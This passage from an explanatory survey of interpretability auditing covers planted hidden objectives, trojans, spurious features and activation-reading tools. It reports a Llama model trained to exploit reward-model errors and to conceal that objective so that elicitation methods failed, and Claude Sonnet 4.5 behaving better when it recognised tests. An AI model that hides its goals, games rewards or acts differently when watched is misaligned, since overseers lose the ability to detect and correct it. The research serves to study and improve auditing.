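reward = number of errors that the answer could exploit and did exploit.

They then trained the model to prefer the two best answers to the two worst. This technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on the contrast between a preferred answer and a rejected one. They again held out five errors, and the trained model exploited those more often than before. When they instead trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out errors less than it had before this phase, so it had apparently learned habits rather than a general objective.

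In the last phase, Claude generated ways to make the model reveal its objective, and the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that concealed it. The model then almost never revealed the objective, even when the interrogator already knew it. Two methods that had worked on the original essentially failed on the copy. Asking the original to write the user's side of a conversation had revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant had done so in 11.4%.

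Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside it with a sparse autoencoder from Goodfire, which had never seen the fictional documents. For each feature *j* they added up

*S*<sub>j</sub> = sum over all prompts *x* of *z*<sub>j</sub>(*x*),

where *z*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) is the activation of the feature at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active wherever the model exploited an error, whether it was adding needless decimal places or recommending films, and it was also active on the fictional documents.

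In the original Llama, however, this feature responded mainly to chemistry terms and other technical text, including some about machine learning. An auditor who labelled it from ordinary text, as SHIFT's users labelled theirs, would probably have written "chemistry" and not examined it further. The researchers, unlike such an auditor, already knew what they were looking for. They did not run a game with the copy, so they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

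The copy is also a weaker example of a general objective. When the researchers described new errors in the prompt, Llama followed the preferences of reward models only slightly more often than those of other people, and the difference may have been due to chance.

### Google DeepMind's test for a proxy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed a general way to choose which problems to practise on. The company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now recommends choosing a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. A proxy is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

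The team had learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, without finding out whether more accurate autoencoders were more useful. It learned more by using them on specific tasks. The autoencoders mostly failed to produce classifiers that generalized better to unfamiliar data, but they did help people discover things nobody was looking for, including the hidden goal in Anthropic's game.

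The team's main example of a good proxy comes from a real audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The direction might also have carried some concepts related to misalignment and so caused part of the bad behaviour, though the team doubts it. A current model that already behaves differently under test is about the best proxy available for learning how to stop future models from doing so.

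Google DeepMind also names the hidden-objective game as a proxy for finding hidden goals in powerful future systems, but calls it "far from a perfect proxy" because some of the winning methods amounted to an elaborate search for suspicious documents.

These examples are all language models, so applying the test to image classifiers is an inference. If the goal is to find hidden objectives, the dog classifier seems to fail the test. A better score on it would make few people more confident that a similar agent could work out why a chatbot puts chocolate in an omelette. Google DeepMind is wary of using even toy models, tiny language models and models with planted behaviours for open-ended exploration, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. An 18-layer image network is further from the frontier than most of these.

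The answer may be different if the goal is to control what a model learns when developers cannot remove a spurious cue from its training data. This was the aim of the concept ablation project, one of the team's worked examples. In the long run, the cue that matters might be a hint that the model is in training. The version of Waterbirds in which every background matches the bird has the same structure as the project's training data, so an image classifier could serve as a first proxy that takes little compute. Google DeepMind would presumably still ask for a convincing reason to expect the result to carry over, and for a comparison with the simplest methods.

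Some readers rejected the whole approach. One objected, much as Ngo had to Marks's metric, that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. A researcher might study image models because they are interesting, this reader argued, and discover something that no proxy task would have led them to. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind accepts that curiosity can lead to useful results, but suggests spending about two weeks on it before looking for a task that tests the result. Neither argument is a reason to think image audits are good practice for finding hidden objectives in particular.

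### Whether a planted objective is just as artificial

Planting an objective in a language model may only replace one artificial flaw with another. The dog classifier's flaw is in one respect more natural, because the network learned to rely on the background during ordinary training, even though the experimenters had arranged the pictures. In the auditing game, the experimenters described the flaw in documents and trained the model to memorise it.

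After training on the documents, the model revealed information about reward-model errors in 2.4% of the texts it generated from an empty prompt. One of the researchers attributed this entirely to the way they had trained it, and expected roughly 0% if the documents had been part of the model's original training data. He also thought the documents plausibly mattered for every auditing technique in the study, because they gave the model an explanation of its own behaviour that it could state. If an objective instead arose by accident during reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents for an auditor to find.

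Marks adds that the repeated training left the model less coherent and generally stranger than any model a company would release. It sometimes made mistakes about its own objective, such as treating a reward model as part of a chatbot.

He still considers it a good testbed because it has properties that no image classifier has. The model could state its goal but normally withholds it, and it behaves badly in ways that nobody trained into it. These properties make a hidden objective hard to audit, however the objective got there. The artificial origin matters most for methods that exploit it. Finding the incriminating documents is little help in auditing a model that never had any. Tracing the chocolate back to a belief about reward models is closer to what a real audit would need, even though the belief came from the documents.

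Researchers can also measure and reduce some of the artificiality. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that researchers should check not only that a planted behaviour appears, but also that the model keeps its knowledge, can still hold a conversation, and produces reasoning that reads like that of the model it came from. They retrained 80 small models from an earlier project, each with a secret rule for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. The released versions had 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality and 46.7% for natural reasoning. Retraining with DPO recovered much of the loss.

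The damage affected what interpretability tools could find. The logit lens, one of these tools, translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. In a different collection of 19 models with harmless quirks, it tended to reveal the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An artificial testbed can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. It can also make a tool look better, because narrow fine-tuning may leave traces of the flaw in the activations.

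Wang and colleagues suggest a simple repair. They take a weighted average of the original model's weights *W*<sub>0</sub> and the weights *W*<sub>1</sub> of the model with the planted behaviour,

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>0</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>1</sub>.

The behaviour is at full strength when *q* = 1 and absent when *q* = 0. Values in between weaken the behaviour but keep the model closer to the original.

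They tried this on language models with planted spurious features. One model learned to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, another to choose aggressive treatment for the young, and a third to choose low doses for Asian patients. To check that a model relied on the feature, the researchers compared

*r* = share of biased answers when the feature is present

with *r*<sub>c</sub>, the share when they removed the feature and left the rest of the case unchanged. A successful plant has a high *r* and a low *r*<sub>c</sub>. Averaging the weights preserved more of the original model's abilities, and an AI auditor's success at finding the biases again tracked how well the models had kept them.

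Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) address artificiality in *Who's the Evil Twin?* with a game between two teams. One team trains two similar models, only one of them on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, and makes them nearly indistinguishable on harmless data. The other team has to identify the model trained on the harmful data. General oddities from the extra training should appear in both models, so they are less likely to reveal which model it is.

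## Ground truth: planted flaws, natural flaws and flaws nobody suspected

An experimenter who plants a flaw in a model can mark an auditor's answer right or wrong. If the auditor started with that flaw as a hypothesis, as MAIA did with the background, a high score shows only that it can confirm a hypothesis. A high score shows that the auditor can discover flaws when only the experimenter knew about the flaw, as in Anthropic's auditing game. Nobody knows what flaws a new frontier model has, so an auditor's answer can't be checked against a known one.

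Even then, the developers can check any flaw that the auditor reports. They can't check how many the auditor missed. The usual names for these two quantities are

precision = (real flaws that the auditor reports) / (everything the auditor reports),

recall = (real flaws that the auditor reports) / (all the real flaws there are).

Researchers can estimate precision by testing each reported flaw. They need a complete list of flaws to estimate recall, and they can make one only for the flaws they planted.

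### Trojans in an ImageNet classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. Four respond to a patch, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network label the image "bullfrog". Four respond to a style, so that a photograph redrawn in the texture of elephant skin is labeled "ice cream". Four respond to an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork, which makes the network label the image "cicada".

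The researchers planted the patches and styles by altering about one training picture in 3,000 and changing its label. For the ordinary objects, they only changed labels, on about one training picture in 1,500, choosing ones that already contained the object. The network learned to connect forks with cicadas much as any ImageNet network learns to connect forks with food, so these four object trojans are the closest to natural spurious features. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a normal test set would have given little sign that anything was wrong.

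On the project's website, Casper and colleagues write that trojans solve the problem of an unknown ground truth. They first tested 16 attribution methods, which score each pixel as saliency maps do, on pictures where the trojan's patch was plainly visible. They measured how well each method's pixel scores correlated with a mask marking the patch, and compared the result with that of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers parts of the picture and measures how much the network's answer changes.

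Attribution methods cannot reveal a trigger that is missing from the auditor's pictures, so the main test covered nine methods that start from a class, such as "cicada", and search for images that push the network towards it. If a trojan makes the network label images containing a fork as cicadas, something like a fork should appear. Each method had its own survey, in which 100 people saw ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With any single method, people chose correctly no more than 50% of the time overall, and no method worked in general for the style triggers. People did best when they saw the output of all nine methods together.

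The researchers picked the ten internal neurons that most strongly supported the affected class and generated an image for each. These images were less helpful to people looking for the trojan than images generated for the class's own output. An audit that labeled only the most influential units would therefore have been less likely to find the trojan than one that examined the class output.

### Four secret triggers

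Having eight options makes the task easier, because people can recognise a trigger they would never have thought of. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test. The same network contained four more trojans whose triggers only the organisers knew, and entrants could use any method to find them. Five entries guessed at all four triggers, and 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Two entries found all four, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

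One of the two winning methods, TextCAVs, works from a list of words. It turns each word into a direction *v* in the network's activations and measures how strongly the score *f*<sub>k</sub> of class *k* responds to a small step along it:

sensitivity = *v* · ∇*f*<sub>k</sub>.

For the class "drum", ordinary words such as "stick" would probably score high in any network. TextCAVs therefore computes the same score in a clean ImageNet network and lists the words whose scores differ most. "Carrot" scores high for "drum" only in the trojaned network. The other winning method also compared the trojaned network with a clean one.

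Auditors can compare a flawed model with a clean copy only when the flaw was planted. A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier can't get a copy that learned everything except the spurious feature, because the network learned the feature and the disease from the same pictures. So the competition shows that people can discover a trigger nobody has told them about, but the most successful entries relied on a comparison that an auditor of natural flaws couldn't make.

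Casper and colleagues caution that finding a trojan may be much easier than finding a real bug, because planting tends to create a strong link between trigger and answer. Even though the test may be easy, they are reluctant to count failure heavily against a tool, because the benchmark has only 12 trojans and the results may depend on how they designed the survey.

### Explanations for people who don't know what to look for

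A doctor or engineer reading a classifier's explanation usually has no list of possible spurious features to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations under this condition in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images in a single class.

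To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they took pictures that it did not assign to the chosen class *j*, added the signal, and computed

*P*(network answers *j* after the change | it did not answer *j* before).

A network counted as spurious if this measure was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. This is useful ground truth because it shows that the network depends on the tag, not just that the tag was in the training data.

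Some explanations were good at confirming what the researchers already knew, but a user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network relied on it. For the hand X-rays, the researchers compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Maps from the spurious network scored between 0.65 and 0.81, while maps from a normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when the tag was in the picture. On the dog photographs, the simplest method scored higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

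The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies. TCAV detected the reliance when they supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, but it missed the blur even when they supplied that. When they left out the spurious concept, the scores for the remaining concepts were similar for both kinds of network.

200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

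| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (an attribution method) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people a little less keen on the spurious network, but no method led them to reject it conclusively. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it conclusively. A warning without an explanation did not lower the spurious network's rating at all (last row). People needed to know roughly what the flaw was and to have a tool that could test for it.

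Newer methods try to supply the missing suspicion. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in models that rank pictures by how well they match a word. Another model captions every picture, and the method lists the things that the captions mention. For each thing *e* it then computes

gap(*e*) = (share of top-ranked pictures with *e*) − (share of all pictures with *e*).

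Given the query "person", one model ranked smiling faces and Asian faces higher than their share of the collection would predict. The researchers had not named either association in advance. When they repeated the search on a second collection of faces, the gap had the same sign for 14 of the 15 associations they could compare, so the associations probably come from the models rather than from one set of photographs.

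Captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not mislead the search. If the captioner mentions *e* in a share *t* of pictures that contain it and a share *f* of pictures that don't, the expected gap in the captions is

(*t* − *f*) × (true gap).

The sign is right as long as *t* is larger than *f*. But if a captioner never mentions a blurred background, *t* = *f* = 0, and the gap is zero however strongly the model relies on the blur. The methods in Adebayo and colleagues' tests also failed on blur, and those in the trojan benchmark failed on style, neither of which is an object that someone can point to and name.

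### Natural flaws across ImageNet

The bird feeders in ImageNet's photographs of hummingbirds are a spurious feature that nobody planted. *Spurious Features Everywhere* describes a search for such features across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a check in place of a list of known flaws.

The search starts from the weighted activations that a ResNet-50 adds up to get the score of a class. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these vary most among the training pictures of that class, which lets the researchers write the score as

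*f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = constant + α<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + α<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + α<sub>D</sub>(*x*).

Each α is the contribution of one direction. For "hummingbird", one direction corresponds to photographs with a bird feeder, and a feeder is visible in about 15% of the training pictures. The researchers start from a plain grey image and alter it slightly to make one α as large as possible. If the result looks like a feeder with no bird, and the network classifies it as "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification.

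A person looked at ten directions per class, each with its generated image and the five training pictures that scored highest on it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person removed the doubtful cases, 322 spurious features remained across 230 classes.

For the check, the researchers searched a collection of nine million real photographs for ones that show the feature but not the object. Four different classifiers labeled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti without trains as freight cars, and eucalyptus without animals as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures contained a bee, which is also an ImageNet class, but the classifiers still labeled them "hummingbird". This evidence doesn't depend on a heat map or a person's interpretation of a unit.

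The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 of the features and published them as a benchmark, Spurious ImageNet. For the hummingbird class, a classifier's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability of "hummingbird" to a random photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph of a feeder. The overall score is the average over the 100 classes, and a classifier that ignored the spurious features would score close to 1. The ResNet-50 scored 0.630. Classifiers trained on much larger collections scored around 0.92 but still relied heavily on some features, such as the US flag for "flagpole".

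These scores are biased because a photograph entered the benchmark only if at least two of four particular classifiers had already mistaken it for the class. The benchmark therefore shows which classifiers rely more on these features, but not how often a feeder causes a misclassification in everyday use.

The researchers also built a repair, SpuFix, that needs no retraining. It subtracts the positive part of every spurious contribution from the score:

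new *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) − sum over spurious directions *l* of max(α<sub>l</sub>(*x*), 0).

SpuFix raised the ResNet-50's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the lost accuracy had come from test pictures where cropping had removed the object and the network had correctly guessed it from the surroundings. SpuFix also works on other networks, after a step that finds the matching directions in them, but the gains are smaller. For example, one strong classifier's score rose from 0.882 to 0.907.

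This search has high precision, at least for the features that the researchers tested with photographs. Its recall is unknown, and such searches probably miss a lot. *Salient ImageNet* had already searched the same 1,000 classes by inspecting the five most important neurons for each. Using looser criteria, it reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, yet it missed the bird feeder, the graffiti and the eucalyptus, which were all present in the network it examined. For hummingbirds, the five neurons responded to much the same pictures, so looking at all five revealed little more than looking at one. The later search inspected ten directions per class, so it could also have missed features that further directions would have revealed.

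### What planting leaves behind in a language model

When experimenters plant a flaw in a language model, the planting itself can give the answer away. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 language models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking cakes or bad medical advice. They fed random web text to each model and to its original, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words):

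δ<sub>j</sub> = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation) at position *j*.

When the researchers translated δ into words for a model trained on the cake facts, they got "culinary" and similar terms, even though the web text had nothing to do with cakes. When they added δ to the model's activations as it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote something like a baking manual.

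An AI agent then used this information to try to work out what each model had been trained on. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. The best agent without access to the models' internals did so for 39%, even though it could send each model 50 prompts and the first agent could send only five. The relative gap was wider for specific details, at 30% against 1%.

Minder and colleagues think this result reflects overfitting rather than a success for interpretability. When every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes whatever the input. To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. This made predictions of the training text worse in all three models they tried. It also made predictions of ordinary web text better in two of them, as one would expect if the model had been representing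 cakes even when the text was about something else. Training a model to be a general chatbot left little or no trace of this kind.

An auditor who does well on such models may thus have learned to find traces of narrow training. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible. When they used equal amounts of unrelated text and narrow training text, none of their agents averaged more than the grade for naming the broad subject. However, the mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well.

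In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this remedy less reliable. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often. They did this because a weaker quirk is harder to find regardless of the training method, and earlier comparisons had not always controlled for quirk strength.

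The main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Working the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, mattered more. So did having a clean model learn the quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% in the imitators. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this is because the imitators see only answers in an ordinary style, never the oddly written training texts.

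All of these models have the same known quirk, so the ground truth is equally good for each, but the scores differ by a factor of two or more. A score on one planted flaw depends as much on the recipe as on the tool, and the researchers advise testing tools across many recipes. As in the trojan competition, the strongest results generally required comparison with a reference model. The models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were simple, so it is unknown how much the recipe would affect scores in a frontier model.

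### Ground truth from editing the prompt

A photograph of a feeder without a hummingbird settles a question about a flaw that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, do something similar with text. Their system, CHIVE, works through real conversations in four steps:

1. Run a language model 30 times on the same prompt.
2. Have a second model read the answers and flag any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
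3. Have an AI agent propose causes and test each one by editing the prompt, running the model 30 more times and counting how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge decide how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in one answer out of 30, so the original names had caused the model's confusion.

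Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effect of the edit as ground truth for scoring, so nobody needed to know about the flaw beforehand. They do not treat the agent's explanation as true, because even a convincing one may be partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moves by at most 15. They discard everything in between. The wide gap reduces the risk of misclassifying an edit by chance. With 30 answers per rate, the standard error of a rate is at most √(0.25/30), or about 9 points, and that of a difference between two rates is at most about 13, so a 50-point change is nearly four times as large.

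Further filters remove vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not recur when an agent made the edit again. For Gemma, filtering reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. This makes the answers more trustworthy but selects for flaws with a single, clear cause.

The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help an auditor predict the effect of an edit. The auditor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The score is the chance that the auditor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour than to a randomly chosen edit that did not.

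| What the auditor could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder (describes activations in sentences) | 0.808 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The same was true for a second target model and with auditors from OpenAI and Google, except that the autoencoders made Google's auditor considerably worse. More tool calls and better instructions made no difference either.

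The auditor changed between 8% and 16% of its answers after using the tools, but the corrections and new errors cancelled out. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, without connecting them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge found that the descriptions explicitly said one caused the other in only 3 of 479 cases where it did. In one of the new errors, Gemma had been asked about a streaming service and picked a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name came from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, but the tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the auditor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

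The same kinds of tools did well on planted quirks because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a planted quirk often shows up as something that doesn't belong. If a concept is active that appears nowhere in the conversation, the auditor has a lead. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was visible in the prompt, and the auditor needed to link it to the mistake. A list of active features looks much the same whether or not that link exists. The unit labels in an image audit have the same limitation, so MAIA had to base its verdicts on experiments.

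The researchers also tested another defence of the tools, that they suggest causes nobody would have thought of. They took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had supplied the explanation, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least six times out of ten. Four cases is a small sample, and guessing the cause of a visible oddity is easier than noticing the oddity in the first place.

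The study's relevance to audits is limited because its tools could only read activations. The researchers ruled out changing them because that would come close to running the experiment whose result the auditor was supposed to predict. The finding therefore does not count against methods that switch features off, as SHIFT and most image audits do. A more basic limit is that anyone who can edit the prompt has no need to predict what the edit will do. Interpretability is most useful where no clean edit exists, for example when developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues defend their benchmark as a proxy for such cases, on the grounds that a tool that fails when answers can be checked is less likely to succeed when they can't.

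### Confirming a flaw and counting the missed ones

Image classifiers offer better ground truth than language models for confirming that a reported flaw is real. The auditor can find or make a picture that contains the feature but not the object, then check whether the network still reports the object. This settles the matter without a clean copy of the network or a judge's opinion. Prompt edits come close to this for a single odd answer from a language model, but they work less well for a hidden objective. If a model adds chocolate to recipes, removing the word "recipe" from the prompt would stop the chocolate from appearing but would not show what objective it served.

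Researchers therefore have to plant an objective in a language model, not an image classifier, to test whether an auditor can name it. Because they planted the objective, they know the right answer better than they could from any search for natural flaws. But they also have to show that the auditor found the objective and not traces of the training method used to plant it. Given Szablewski and colleagues' results, this probably means planting the objective in several different ways.

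Flaws that nobody suspected are the hardest to account for in either setting. Planted flaws can at least help to estimate their number. Suppose an audit of an image classifier finds 15 of 20 planted triggers and also 300 natural spurious features. If natural features are as easy to find as planted ones, the audit finds about 75% of them, and the network has about

300 / 0.75 = 400

in total, so the auditor has missed about 100. But if planted triggers are easier to find, as Casper and colleagues suspect, 75% is too generous. With a true recall of 30%, the same 300 findings would imply 1,000 natural features and 700 missed. The same calculation for a language model would need a count of separate hidden objectives, and a model may have only one. An audit either finds it or doesn't, and a recall of 75% on planted objectives would then be at best an optimistic guess at the chance that it does.

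## Scale: from fifty units to a frontier model

MAIA could run several experiments on each of its 50 units. A sparse autoencoder for a language model can have millions of features, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out is too many for people to interpret by hand. That project uses language models to label the features, then scores the labels automatically. Automation makes it feasible to label a million features, but at that scale even a low error rate produces many wrong labels.

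### A 1% false-alarm rate

If an auditor wrongly flags a share α of the harmless parts of a network, then *n* harmless parts produce on average

α × *n* false alarms.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an audit of 50 units produces half a false alarm on average, and an audit of a million features produces 10,000. Checking those 10,000 at half an hour each would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. If ten other features belong to a hidden objective and the auditor flags them all, only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

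The auditor can require stronger evidence before flagging a feature, but this also misses more real flaws. In this illustration, each feature has a suspicion score. Scores average 0 for harmless features and 3 for flawed ones, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of raising the score needed for a flag.

| Score needed | False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million features | Flawed features caught |
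|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 10,000 | 75% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 46% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 100 | 24% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 10 | 10% |

An auditor with 50 units can use the first row and catch three-quarters of the flaws, with half a false alarm on average. With a million features and an equally good test, the auditor would have to miss nine flaws in ten to get down to ten false alarms.

Adding a second test works better than raising the threshold if the two tests' errors are independent. If a feature has to score above 2.33 on both, about 100 false alarms remain and the auditor catches 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the flaws, compared with 24% with a higher threshold. Two labels based on the same few examples wouldn't be independent, because an unrepresentative set of examples would distort both.

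Auditors can also filter the features with a cheap measure and inspect only what is left. SHIFT's users did this when they read only the 67 features that most influenced the classifier. The share of flaws that such an audit finds is

(share of flaws that pass the filter) × (share of those that the auditor recognises).

If 40% of the relevant features pass the filter and the auditor recognises 75% of those, the audit finds 30%. The results don't show the loss, because nobody looked at the discarded features. The losses are also systematic. SHIFT's filter worked because gender strongly influenced the classifier's answers on the biographies at hand. A model that misbehaves only when it has proof that it is outside a test might have a feature that detects such proof, but the feature would be inactive throughout testing, so any ranking by activity or influence would put it last.

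### What one label leaves out

SHIFT's researchers had given up on labelling single neurons in a language model, and many others had concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread much of the evidence. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V-shapes. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer seemed to make sense, but he finds 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret in networks with later architectural improvements.

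He is nearly as optimistic about language models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Even if the estimates are right, a model with a million neurons would have tens of thousands of unexplained poles.

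Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In an example from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. An agent could test all 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 / 2) that fifty units form, but a million units form about 500 billion pairs.

A label may also describe what activates a neuron without mentioning what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates never mentions John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron made two unrelated contributions to the output at once about 1%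 of the time or less.

The same work found that facts are spread over many neurons. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although these neurons mostly represented related concepts. An auditor who switches off one suspicious neuron and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the neuron is irrelevant.

Auditing may take more work in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An auditor who wants to explain one word from the largest model therefore has far more labels to read, even though each neuron may be easier to understand.

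Even with a million correct labels, the auditor would still have to work out what to search for. Someone investigating why a model suggested chocolate in an omelette, for example, would have little reason to search the labels for "reward model".

### Asking questions about activations

Some newer tools serve the same purpose as neuron labels but describe a whole layer's activations at once, so the auditor doesn't have to choose which units to read. One is the activation oracle, the main tool in Szablewski and colleagues' tests. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed it in *Activation Oracles* (2025), building on *LatentQA*, which introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations.

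An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under investigation. The researchers write a question with placeholder tokens in front of it, and add the activations they want to ask about at those positions. If *v* is one of these activations and *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, they replace *h* with

*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*, whichever layer it came from.

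The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as what tone it was supposed to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. This kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as much of it as they like from ordinary text. Training took 90 hours of GPU time for a model with 70 billion parameters.

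The researchers then asked the oracles about models that had learned secrets. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a task where the model secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method scored 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so they had generalized beyond the cases they were trained on.

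They also make many wrong guesses and don't indicate when they are unsure, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. An oracle also answers only the questions someone asks it. For each secret, the researchers wrote two questions by hand and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. The researchers knew what kind of secret the model had, but an auditor of a frontier model would not.

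In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and found that rephrasing a question could raise or lower scores by 10%. When they asked one of these oracles about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up story about memorable brand names.

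### Descriptions without a question

The main subject of that paper, from Anthropic, is a tool that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under investigation. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. If *ĥ* is its attempt, training minimises the average of

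‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The researchers report the quality of the result as

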